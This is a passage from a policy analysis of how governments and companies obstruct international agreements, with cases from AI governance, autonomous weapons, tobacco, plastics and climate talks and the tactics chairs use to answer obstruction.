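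Worries about monitoring can also be a pretext. Fearon notes that American military officers often raised them against SALT I, the first US-Soviet agreement to limit strategic arms, when they actually disliked its terms. A government that fears cheating has a reason to help design better checks, so the concern is less convincing from a government that shows no interest in any method of checking.

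### Free riding when nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether the fear of a shared catastrophe is enough to stop governments from free riding. They had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions.

Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips and another €20 that could not be spent but could be lost. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

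In one version the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. They could reach it if each spent €6 on 15 chips. A player who bought fewer would save at most a few euros but could make everyone, including himself, lose €15. Eight of the ten groups avoided the catastrophe. In another version the players knew the threshold but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten groups avoided the catastrophe.

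In the other two versions, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip reduced the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Each chip was therefore worth about €0.20 to the buyer, including the €0.05 return, and about €2 to the whole group. But once the cheap chips had run out, each one cost the buyer €1, so players again had an incentive to let others pay.

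The 20 groups that did not know the threshold bought fewer than 80 chips on average, while the groups that knew it bought more than 150. Sixteen of the 20 bought so few that catastrophe was certain. The other four still had a risk of at least 80 percent, and all four suffered the loss.

The players' promises also became less reliable. When they knew the threshold, 98 percent contributed at least what they had pledged. When they did not, 82 percent contributed less than they had pledged in one version and 75 percent in the other. A generous pledge is therefore weak evidence of a player's intentions when the threshold is uncertain.

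Even a little uncertainty about a threshold can cause collective action to fail. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* varied the range of possible thresholds around 150 chips. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that no group succeeded when the range was 140 to 160 or wider, while 40 percent did when it was 145 to 155.

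Hurlstone and colleagues then ran their own game with 240 players in groups of six. It lasted ten rounds so that players could see whether others kept their promises. Nine of ten groups that knew the threshold was $120 contributed enough to reach it. Only three of ten contributed that much when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Another ten groups started with that same range but were unexpectedly warned halfway through that the threshold was between $108 and $132, and seven of them contributed at least $120. With so few groups, this improvement over the unwarned groups could have been due to chance.

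These results suggest that governments may need to know where a danger begins before they will cooperate, and that warnings about its severity may not be enough. Scientists have not identified a level of AI capability at which humans would lose control, and governments disagree about whether such a level exists. Barrett and Dannenberg see a similar problem in the climate talks, where countries agreed on a limit of 2°C and then pledged less than it required.

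The comparison with states is limited because the students had equal resources, played for small sums, and did not have to answer to a parliament or to companies lobbying at home. No player could profit from the catastrophe or veto the others' contributions, so the games provide evidence about free riders but not about blockers.

### Refusal of UN authority

A government may also object to the body that would make the rules. The United States did so in early 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid,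 and not to try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

The United States had made a similar argument in 2025 against a resolution on military AI. It said the resolution risked leading to "centralised control over a critical technology", and that an attempt to determine AI's future at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* quotes both statements.

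A defender of this position could add that AI affects medicine, policing, trade and defence, so a body with authority over AI would gain influence over matters that states have kept for themselves. Most UN members build no advanced models, and they could vote for restrictions that would directly burden only a few countries. International rules are also slow to amend, so a mistaken rule might remain in force long after the technology had changed.

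These are serious objections to a global regulator, but the UN bodies cannot regulate AI. The panel may not prescribe policy, and the main practical result of the resolution on military AI was a three-day informal exchange in Geneva. The American argument is therefore mostly about where such steps might lead. Spain's representative replied that AI makes countries interdependent, which requires "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". The UN is also the only place where many developing countries have a say in those frameworks.

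A government that objects to the UN may still accept another forum. The United States agreed to a dialogue on AI with China in September 2026, although it has not been asked to accept any limits there. The objection may also be temporary. The United States voted for the resolution on military AI in 2024, before its change of administration.

### Disagreement about the risk or the remedy

Some governments accept that a technology is dangerous but think the proposed treaty is the wrong answer. Russia makes this argument about autonomous weapons. In a working paper for the CCW, it opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium, and proposed that experts study how existing law applies (Russian Federation, 2021). It later maintained that humanitarian law already applies in full to these weapons and needs no adaptation (Russian Federation, 2024). Russia has also pointed out to the UN that states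 have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons.

These arguments have some merit. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon. A ban without a clear definition might also cover defensive systems that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Supporters of a treaty reply that machines selecting their own targets raise problems that existing law did not anticipate. A chair can test Russia's concern about definitions by proposing a definition, but this will achieve little if Russia rejects the goal. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) called the goal of a UN resolution on autonomous weapons "unacceptable".

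Some governments also object to a remedy even though they support much of its purpose. In 2025 France and Britain joined Russia and the United States in voting against a United Nations resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution demanded human control, and the vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. France and Britain had already publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons, so their votes alone do not show that they wanted machines to decide whether to use them.

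Even a government's basic position can be hard to establish. RBC-Ukraine, citing *The Guardian*, lists Germany among the countries that wanted a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons in November 2026. But according to Head Topics, the German foreign ministry said it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol and might also support another mandate. Other delegations would need to ask Germany which it preferred, and under what conditions.

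### Linkage to another quarrel: Poland in 2020

A government can stop a text on AI over a dispute that has little to do with AI. In October 2020, when the Council of the European Union was preparing to adopt conclusions on AI and fundamental rights, Poland objected to the words "gender equality". Its representatives argued that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights did not use the term "gender", so there was no need to mention it in a text on AI.

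The other members disagreed strongly but could not persuade Poland. Germany, which held the Council's rotating presidency, concluded that consensus was impossible and issued the text as presidency conclusions instead of a common Council position. Presidency conclusions express only the presidency's position and do not need every member's agreement.

The political scientists Hendrik Schopmans and Jelena Cupać argue that this was part of a wider campaign against liberal norms in international organisations. Conservative governments and campaign groups search drafts for terms such as "gender" and demand their removal. They are willing to let the whole initiative fail because their beliefs about the family matter more to them than anything else the text would achieve.

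One of Schopmans and Cupać's examples is a 2019 Security Council resolution on sexual violence in war. The United States threatened to veto it over the phrase "sexual and reproductive health", which it read as a euphemism for abortion. The other members removed the phrase. Schopmans and Cupać expect more such conflicts as governments move from general AI principles to binding rules, and they expect that either the rules will lose their protections against discrimination or the talks will collapse.

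Most of their evidence of a pattern comes from other subjects, and Poland is their only case of a blocked text on AI. The danger also depends on the decision rule. The EU later adopted its AI Act under a procedure in which a qualified majority can outvote a single member. But the mechanism is plausible wherever one state has a veto, and a chair who looks for the objection in the technical parts of the draft can miss it.

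Poland was closer to a holdout than a blocker, because it gave no sign of opposing the rest of the text. Deleting two words might have satisfied Poland and changed little about AI policy. But for the other members, those words concerned a basic right, and conceding would have encouraged the same demand in the next negotiation.

Linkage does not always lead to a veto. Ukraine supported the UN scientific panel itself but abstained in the vote on it because it had serious reservations about the expert Russia nominated.

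### Tests of motive

Negotiators can test why a government objects by asking it to propose wording it would accept. A holdout or a government with a sincere concern has a reason to do this, while a blocker may prefer to criticise other people's drafts.

This test can mislead in both directions. A small delegation may propose no text because it has no lawyer to draft it or is waiting for instructions. A blocker may propose a lot of text to use up time. In Geneva in November 2026, Russia demanded changes to passages of the report that were unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The content of the proposals therefore matters more than their number. An amendment that would leave the agreement with no practical effect doesn't show that a government wants to agree.

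Negotiators can also offer to meet a government's demand and see whether the demand changes. A holdout's demand should stay the same, but a holdout that wins one concession easily may ask for another, much like Stedman's greedy spoiler. A concession can also change the meaning of other clauses and create a real new problem.

A demand that never changes can mislead too, because a blocker may choose one that the others can never meet. At the CCW's 2021 review conference, the United States said that it preferred a non-binding text and Russia did not want to tie its hands in advance, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Five years later both still opposed binding rules, but the United States compromised on the length of the next mandate. Negotiators need to test each demand separately, because a government may compromise on one and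 not on another.

Another clue is whether the objector argues about substance or procedure. A government that wants different rules will usually say what is wrong with the proposed ones. Repeated disputes over the agenda or the right to attend can prevent that discussion from starting. On the first day in Geneva, Russia objected to the participation of observers. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats involved in the talks said Russia had obstructed deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a consensus text.

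But those diplomats were taking part in the dispute. Rules on attendance and speaking also affect the result, and a state that ignores a breach may find it harder to object next time. Egypt's delegation shouted at the president of the same conference because the talks had excluded several states that were not parties. Wanting more states to take part is hardly a sign of hostility to an agreement. Arguments about substance can also mislead, as the American officers' complaints about monitoring SALT I did.

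Finally, negotiators can ask whether the objector would accept a vote. A free rider should be glad to let the majority proceed, while a blocker in the minority has a strong reason to insist on consensus. The United States requested the vote on the UN panel, lost it, and did not prevent the panel from starting work. But a government may accept a vote only because the result will not bind it, so its acceptance does not show that it would help carry out the decision.

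A refusal to vote is also ambiguous. In the CCW, which has no voting option, negotiators can ask instead whether the objector would let the others take the subject to another forum. Russia has called such a move, including to the UN, "counterproductive", and says the CCW balances humanitarian concerns with states' legitimate defence interests. That position protects Russia's veto, but a government might also hold it sincerely if it believed a weapons treaty without the main military powers would achieve little.

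## Dealing with companies that work against an agreement

Companies have no vote on a treaty, and they usually attend the talks as observers, if at all. They still influence the result because they build the systems an AI treaty would regulate and know more about them than most officials do.

### Company incentives and channels

A company's view of a proposed rule depends partly on what the rule would cost its competitors. Suppose every developer had to spend €20 million a year on safety tests. A company with annual revenue of €10 billion would spend 0.2 percent of it on the tests, while a company with €40 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the rule because it would remove a rival, and the small one might fight it without being against safety. Large developers also sell in many countries, so they may prefer one international rule to dozens of national ones.

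A company that opposes an agreement can start by lobbying its own government. Ministries write their delegates' instructions before the talks begin, so a company that persuades the right ministry may not need to persuade anyone else. The delegates then present the company's objection to the chair as a national position.

Some governments also put company employees on their delegations as advisers, who can then sit in closed meetings and learn which concessions other states are prepared to make. Companies that aren't in these meetings still supply many of the facts negotiators need. For example, if negotiators want developers to be able to interrupt a model, they need to know whether this is possible once customers run their own copies. A developer can answer such questions accurately but leave out facts that weaken its case.

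After governments have signed an agreement, a company can fund opposition to ratification, which may be easier than influencing the talks. In the United States a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block it. In 1997 American industry groups paid for a large advertising campaign against the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and the United States never ratified it. But the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 that summer against a treaty on such terms, so the advertisements may have made little difference.

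### Private companies in the Council of Europe convention

The best documented dispute over whether a treaty should cover companies arose during negotiations on the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The European Commission wanted an "opt-out" model, under which states would have to apply the treaty to private companies unless they chose to exempt them. Negotiators also considered an "opt-in" model, under which the treaty would cover private companies only if a state chose to include them.

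The United States, an observer in the talks, insisted on the opt-in model. By June 2023, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported an American-led push to exclude private companies from the treaty. The dispute was still unresolved early the next year. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. On 5 March 2024, civil society groups warned that the draft risked "giving companies a free pass" and urged negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally, in ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024).

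Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) requires each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may amend the declaration at any time.

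A party therefore cannot lawfully ignore the risks that companies create, but it can largely decide how to address them. The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly called the separate treatment of the private sector "a significant loophole". According to EU Monitor, the European Union has prepared a declaration that would apply the treaty's obligations to companies through its AI Act. Another party could choose weaker measures.

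The companies seem to have done little at the talks to bring about this outcome. Hoxtell (2025) interviewed participants for *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* and found that business representatives held back because they realised early that the outcome would suit them. Those who attended, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the International Chamber of Commerce, saw value in a binding treaty on human rights and mainly wanted a narrow definition of AI and consistency with existing rules. US companies expected no new regulation from the treaty, while European ones would have to comply with the AI Act anyway.

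Hoxtell attributes the American position to domestic law. Congress had not agreed on how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could direct federal agencies far more easily than private companies. But companies also lobby Congress, and interviews about the talks cannot show how much that lobbying contributed to the lack of a law.

The United States was a holdout, as defined earlier, because it signed in September 2024 after winning most of what it wanted. To get that signature, which does not oblige the United States to ratify, negotiators accepted a weaker rule for every party.

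### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an example of a text that companies can refuse openly. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but the code explains how to comply with duties that the AI Act already imposes.

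| Company | Decision in July 2025 | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Refused | Legal uncertainty, and measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Supports AI safety, but considered the other rules harmful |
| Google | Signed with reservations | The code had improved, but could still slow approvals and expose trade secrets |
| OpenAI | Signed | A workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe |
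| Anthropic | Signed | The code supports transparency, safety and accountability |

Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Outlook Business (2025) reports the reasons for xAI's decision, Euronews (2025) those for Google's, and The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* those for OpenAI's. Anthropic gave its own reasons. The French developer Mistral also signed, although it had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act, a request the Commission declined.

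A signature is weak evidence that a company supports regulation, because signing brought benefits. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and observers expected them to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A refusal is also ambiguous, since Meta refused to sign but later joined a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*.

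The code went ahead despite Meta's refusal to sign. The European Commission's list of signatories, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, includes 21 companies that accepted all three chapters, and xAI, which accepted only one. Meta is still not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the EU AI Act.

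The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, fine a developer up to 3 percent of its global turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Later that month its AI Office sent developers their first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, says the requests show that the office expects a company either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

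It is not yet clear whether refusing has harmed Meta. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent one set of requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. The other set concerned safety, and the Commission has not named the companies that received it.

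The AI summit declarations and the Paris Call are not backed by any such law, so a company that refuses to sign them loses only whatever goodwill or influence signing would have brought. Governments that want a voluntary code to matter could agree in advance that companies that don't sign must meet the same standard in another way.

### Developers that ask for rules

In 2026 several frontier developers called for binding rules or a slower pace of development. Some critics suspect that such companies want to shape the rules in their own favour. A leading developer might seek a licensing system that its smaller rivals cannot afford, or a pause that preserves its lead. A company that is behind might want a pause to catch up.

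The companies can answer that no developer can slow down much on its own, because its customers and investors would move to less careful competitors. On this view, a company that asks for a common rule while continuing to compete is not being hypocritical. They can add that rules need not burden small firms, as the EU reserves its strictest duties for the most advanced models. A rule may also be good even if it helps a large company.

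These are reasonable answers, and a chair does not have to settle what a company privately wants. The chair can learn more by comparing what the company calls for in general with its position on a particular draft. A company that helps an agreement should be willing to name the duties it would accept, including some that would burden it more than its rivals. It should also keep supporting the agreement when the draft is amended. If it endorses independent testing in principle but opposes every draft that would give testers access to its models, its endorsement is of little use to the negotiators.

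Negotiators can also compare what a company says at an international conference with what it and its trade associations tell legislators at home. A contradiction would be strong evidence that the company is steering the talks. Consistency is weaker evidence of good faith, because much lobbying is private and a company can consistently support rules that suit it. Objecting to one clause does not prove that a company opposes the whole agreement, as xAI's acceptance of the safety chapter illustrates.

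### Article 5.3 of the tobacco convention

The World Health Organization's tobacco control convention, in force since 2005, contains the best-known treaty rule against industry influence. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. Governments had good evidence for such a rule. In 2000 an expert inquiry used internal company documents, which lawsuits in the United States had forced into the open, to describe how the industry had tried to undermine the organisation's work, partly through consultants who hid their links to the industry.

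The parties adopted guidelines in 2008 on how to apply the article. Under these guidelines, officials should meet the tobacco industry only when regulation strictly requires it, and should do so openly. Governments should reject voluntary codes that the industry offers as substitutes for law, and should not put its employees on delegations to the treaty's conferences. The same limits apply to state-owned tobacco companies.

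In a 2017 study in the journal *Globalization and Health*, Fooks, Smith, Lee and Holden found that governments had applied the article partially and unevenly. A common weakness is that health ministries follow the guidelines while trade, finance or agriculture ministries continue to meet the industry. The same year, Reuters reported, based on internal documents, that Philip Morris International had run a campaign to influence the treaty's conferences through national delegations. The company replied that talking to governments was part of its normal business.

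It is hard to measure how much influence the article has prevented, because countries that apply it strictly may have been more committed to tobacco control from the start. But it does give officials a legal reason to decline a meeting, and it gives campaigners a standard to hold those officials to.

AI negotiators would find it hard to copy the rule. The guidelines assume that the tobacco industry's interests can never be reconciled with those of public health, and health officials do not need a cigarette company's help to reduce smoking. But governments want people to use AI, and many of the measures under discussion require developers' cooperation. There is also no public archive on AI companies comparable to the tobacco documents. Two parts of the guidelines would still be useful, the publication of meetings and the ban on company employees in national delegations.

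### Counting lobbyists at the plastics talks

The Center for International Environmental Law, which campaigns for a strong plastics treaty, tried to measure industry influence on the UN treaty talks. It searched the UN's published participant lists for representatives of fossil fuel and chemical companies and of groups that work for them. It found 143 in Nairobi in November 2023, 196 in Ottawa in April 2024, 220 in Busan in late 2024 and 234 in Geneva in August 2025. In Geneva, 19 of them were on national delegations.

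The method can miss lobbyists from industries the group did not include and people who register under another affiliation. It can also count people who came only to listen. The increase might reflect a greater effort to influence the treaty, or more interest as the talks approached their deadline.

Even a perfect count of lobbyists would not show what they achieved. Oil-producing states had their own reasons to resist limits on plastic production, and disputes over voting rules also held up the talks. A count also omits company lobbying in national capitals, and a falling count can wrongly suggest declining influence. In the Council of Europe talks, according to Hoxtell, business attendance fell considerably after July 2023 because companies were content with how the text was developing.

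Participant lists are most useful for identifying who is on a national delegation. A delegate who finds that an oil company employee is advising another government can ask that government whose position it is presenting.

### Safeguards for a chair or secretariat

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to introduce. A secretariat can ask every participant, including members of national delegations, to state who employs them, who paid for their attendance and whether they hold a financial interest in an AI company. It can publish the answers before the talks begin. The paperwork is harder for small delegations, and the loss of privacy may deter a few experts. Disclosure depends on honest answers, because a secretariat can rarely check them and has little power over a government that gives false ones. Even honest answers would not show how a company influenced a delegation's instructions.

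The organisers can go further by using badge rules to print each participant's employer on the badge, place companies in a separate category, or ask governments to keep company employees out of closed meetings. A government may object that it alone decides who represents it, and could block the rule if the body works by consensus. Excluding company employees may also deprive poorer countries of their only technical advisers, unless someone else pays for replacements.

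The Council of Europe went further and admitted only states to the group that drafted its convention, because officials wanted to work faster and stop leaks. But the rule excluded campaigners as well as companies, and the group's documents were classified, so organisations could not easily consult their members. Hoxtell reports that outsiders received drafts with little time to comment and that civil society groups often had to repeat their points in plenary meetings. Excluding companies also did not keep their preferences out of the text, since governments already shared many of them.

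Independent technical advice can replace some of the expertise that these restrictions remove. The EU's AI Office has a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. A treaty conference could appoint a smaller group to answer delegates' questions and check companies' claims. This takes money and time, and many of the best-qualified people have worked for a developer or depend on one for research funding. Excluding all of them could leave the group without enough expertise. Any who are admitted should disclose their interests and stay out of questions that affect a former employer.

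Outside experts with no conflicts of interest may still lack the most relevant evidence, because it may concern models that a company has not released. The AI Office can legally demand access to a model, but the chair of a treaty conference can only ask for it. The chair can invite companies to submit evidence in writing, publish as much as security allows, and have the independent group question the companies before delegates rely on it. Companies will still withhold some of what they know, especially if they expect competitors to read it.

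## Recognising the methods of obstruction and answering them in the room

Most methods of obstruction are ordinary negotiating moves taken to excess. Every delegation sometimes questions an agenda or disputes a sentence, so a chair learns little from a single objection and has to look for a pattern.

A chair has few formal powers beyond opening and closing meetings, recognising speakers and enforcing the rules, according to IISD's *INC-5.3*. Informally, a chair can issue "non-papers", unofficial texts that let governments explore a compromise without committing to it.

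### Before the talks start

A delegation that wants no agreement can try to stop the talks from reaching their subject by refusing to adopt the agenda, disputing the rules of procedure, or objecting to observers, as Russia did in Geneva in November 2026. Other delegates see a morning of points of order, a long suspension while a few people confer, and then another morning of points of order.

This happened at the first plenary of a new intergovernmental science panel on chemicals, waste and pollution in February 2026. More than 700 participants came to Geneva, including delegates from 127 member governments. The delegates elected a chair but could not agree on rules of procedure, so they left after five days without an agenda, a trust fund or a date for the next session, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026).

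Governments have good reason to fight over rules of procedure, which determine who can outvote whom for as long as a body exists, so this failure does not prove that anyone wanted the panel to fail. A delegation that is trying to stall, however, tends to respond to each concession by disputing another rule or reopening a settled one.

A chair can try to settle the rules by circulating drafts months ahead and consulting each regional group, so that the opening session can begin with substance. But this gives an objector an earlier chance to cause delay, and governments eager to start may accept rules they later regret.

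Negotiators can also apply draft rules provisionally. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 5 February 2026* (2026) recounts that some members of the chemicals panel suggested borrowing the UN Environment Assembly's rules so that the panel could take decisions faster. The parties to the UN climate convention have applied draft rules since 1995, except the rule on voting. This allowed their talks to begin, but without a voting rule they have had to decide by consensus ever since. Provisional application therefore favours whichever side benefits from the rule's absence.

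The chair can also let delegates discuss the substance informally while a small group deals with procedure. Informal sessions take no decisions, so they need no agreed agenda, but anything delegates agree there must still pass through a formal meeting, where the objector can refuse it. Informal sessions often have no interpretation or public record and usually exclude observers.

### The plastics treaty and the dispute over voting

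The UN talks on plastic pollution show how much a state can gain by leaving a rule unsettled. The UN Environment Assembly decided in March 2022 to negotiate a binding treaty, which governments hoped to finish within two years. The draft rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds majority to decide substantive matters if every effort to reach consensus had failed.

Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* recounts how a small group of countries began to question that rule at the second session, in Paris in 2023. The dispute took up about two of the session's five days. Delegates finally recorded that they disagreed about voting and carried on under the draft rules. From then on, anyone who called for a vote on the treaty would first have had to argue about whether a vote was allowed. The other countries behaved much as if the objectors had won a consensus rule, although they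 had not.

Three more sessions followed, according to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*. In August 2025 delegates met in Geneva for 11 days and still could not agree on whether the treaty should limit plastic production. Many governments then proposed switching to majority voting, according to The Nation's *Global plastics pact stalls, petroleum producers reject plastic reduction* (2025). The chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, resigned in October.

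The voting dispute resurfaced in the election of his successor on 7 February 2026. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Plastic treaty* (2026) reports that Kuwait and ten other countries, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and Brazil, asked for a suspension of "a few hours" so that the three candidates could agree on one of them. Saudi Arabia insisted on consensus. At least 21 countries wanted to vote at once, and many delegates pointed out that governments had already had months to decide.

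The presiding vice-chair, Johanna Lissinger-Peitz of Sweden, gave the candidates two hours to agree and announced that a secret ballot would follow if they did not. The candidates failed to agree, and in the first round of voting Julio Cordano of Chile received 73 of 155 votes, five short of a majority. He won the second round by 92 to 53. Argentina regretted the lack of consensus and asked other delegations not to treat the vote as a precedent.

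Lissinger-Peitz gave the countries that wanted consensus a fair chance to find it, which took about two and a half hours. An open-ended suspension could have used up the one-day session. But governments accept a vote on a chair more easily than a vote on a treaty, because losing a vote on a chair does not commit them to anything. The campaign group IPEN argues in *To Advance the Plastics Treaty, Negotiations Must Move Past Abuse of Consensus* (2026) that the existing rules already allow majority decisions and that negotiators have been too "weak-willed" to use them.

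Cordano has so far preferred informal meetings. Heads of delegation met in Nairobi in the summer of 2026 and in Bangkok in September to help him prepare a reference text, the "Aid to Negotiations". Before the Nairobi meeting, he said in The New Indian Express' *Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair* that the meeting would take no decisions and that he believed an ambitious treaty could still win consensus.

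His approach restarted the discussion, but supporters of a strong treaty have criticised it. Campaigners said the August version of his text diluted key measures (SEJ, *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'*, 2026). Greenpeace Thailand objected that the Bangkok talks excluded observers and the media (News, *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty*, 2026). Cordano told reporters that a deal was possible at the next formal session, in March 2027 (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). In early December governments were still divided over production limits (KSL, *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*).

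### During drafting

Negotiators put square brackets around text they have not agreed on. Brackets are useful when they show where governments disagree, but a delegation can also add so many that the draft becomes unmanageable. During the first week of the 2025 plastics treaty session in Geneva, the draft grew from 22 pages to 35, and the number of brackets rose almost fivefold to nearly 1,500. Many of them reflected real differences among more than 170 governments, so the total does not show how much of the growth was intended to obstruct.

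The table compares five drafting methods with the legitimate conduct they resemble.

| Method | What other delegates see | Ordinary bargaining that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Mass bracketing | Brackets around sentences that nobody had disputed | A few brackets, with an explanation of what would remove them |
| Reopening paragraphs | A return to wording that the group closed days ago | A change in one article alters the meaning of another |
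| Unrelated edits | Hours spent on titles, background passages and punctuation | Lawyers correct inconsistent terms or faulty translations |
| Deleting key terms | The headings survive, but the duties under them disappear | A delegation offers a narrower duty in return |
| Outnumbering small delegations | Many parallel meetings, late hours and frequent new drafts | A long agenda that one group could not finish in time |

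Deletion can be hard to notice because each edit may seem small. Suppose a draft says that developers "shall give independent testers access to each frontier model before release". One delegation asks to replace "shall" with "are encouraged to". It later objects to "independent", because its own testing institute belongs to a ministry, and then asks for "where appropriate" instead of "before release". It can defend each change, but after all three the sentence no longer requires developers to do anything. A delegate can catch this by asking after each edit what a developer would still have to do.

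A large delegation can outnumber a small one without bad intentions. If six drafting groups meet at the same time, a delegation of forty can cover all of them, while a delegation of two misses at least four. The small delegation then has to either accept wording it never discussed or reopen that wording and look obstructive.

A chair can answer mass bracketing by replacing the draft with a clean text containing the chair's own proposed compromises. Objectors then have to justify each change they want. But everyone who dislikes the chair's text can also unite against it. At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, the Danish hosts secretly prepared a compromise that leaked in the first week and damaged trust in them. A year later in Cancún, the Mexican hosts promised that there would be "no Mexican text" and presented a compromise only after open consultations (Monheim, 2015, *The management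 of multilateral negotiations*).

A deadline for amendments can limit how often delegations reopen paragraphs or propose unrelated edits. After a set date, the chair takes up only changes that several delegations support. The deadline can hurt small delegations that are waiting for instructions from home. When decisions require consensus, the deadline is only a convention, because a party can insist on a late amendment by threatening to block the whole text.

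Small drafting groups work faster, but delegates outside the group may reject what it produces. In Copenhagen, about 30 leaders worked out the final deal while some 90 others waited, and several of those left out attacked the result on procedural grounds. Juan Mayr of Colombia, who chaired the biosafety talks in Montreal in 2000, reduced this risk by having spokespeople for five coalitions negotiate at one table while other delegates listened. But with this format, a coalition's most stubborn member can limit what its spokesperson may accept.

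Small delegations can also share lawyers and divide the meetings among themselves. Legal Response International, a charity founded in 2009, gives poorer countries free legal advice on the climate talks. Such help lets a delegation assess a new draft overnight, but it needs funding, and a shared adviser is of little use once coalition members disagree.

### Saudi Arabia in the climate talks

Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge scholar who had worked for the UN climate secretariat, studied how Saudi Arabia had resisted progress in the climate talks (*Striving for No*, 2008). Scholars often assume that governments enter negotiations because they want some kind of agreement, but she believed that Saudi Arabia did not want one. It was the world's largest oil exporter, and a successful agreement would reduce demand for the product that paid for most of its government's budget.

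Saudi Arabia used procedure to obstruct the UN climate talks from the start. Before the first conference of the parties in 1995, it and other oil exporters opposed a rule that would have let a majority adopt a protocol. They succeeded, which gave every party a lasting veto before most governments had begun to negotiate emission limits.

Saudi delegates also contested the science. In Madrid in November 1995, governments went line by line through a summary by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the summary's finding that humans were affecting the climate. The argument took up much of the meeting's time, but the scientists kept their finding, and the governments settled on the phrase "a discernible human influence".

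Another method was linkage. The 1992 climate convention asks its parties to consider countries that depend on fossil fuel exports, so Saudi Arabia had a legal basis for seeking help with lost oil revenue. Its delegates tied this claim to aid for countries that suffer from droughts, floods and rising seas, and resisted progress on one without the other. Small island states, which wanted fast action, therefore had to bargain with a government that could wait.

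The dispute over science continued in Katowice, Poland, in 2018. Most governments wanted the conference to "welcome" an IPCC report on warming of 1.5°C. Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it.

Researchers disagree about whether Saudi strategy has changed. The Climate Social Science Network's *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (2023) reports that Saudi envoys remained among the most active in every part of the talks, still contested new science and showed little sign of a new approach. The Baker Institute describes a "more nuanced and sophisticated" strategy, shaped partly by the state oil company Saudi Aramco, which has had several employees on the negotiating team.

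Both accounts may be right, because a government can improve its methods without changing its aim. Saudi Arabia now promotes carbon capture, which could reduce emissions but could also divert the talks from limits on fossil fuels. Other delegations can judge the proposal by whether Saudi Arabia accepts targets for carbon capture or raises it only when another delegation mentions oil.

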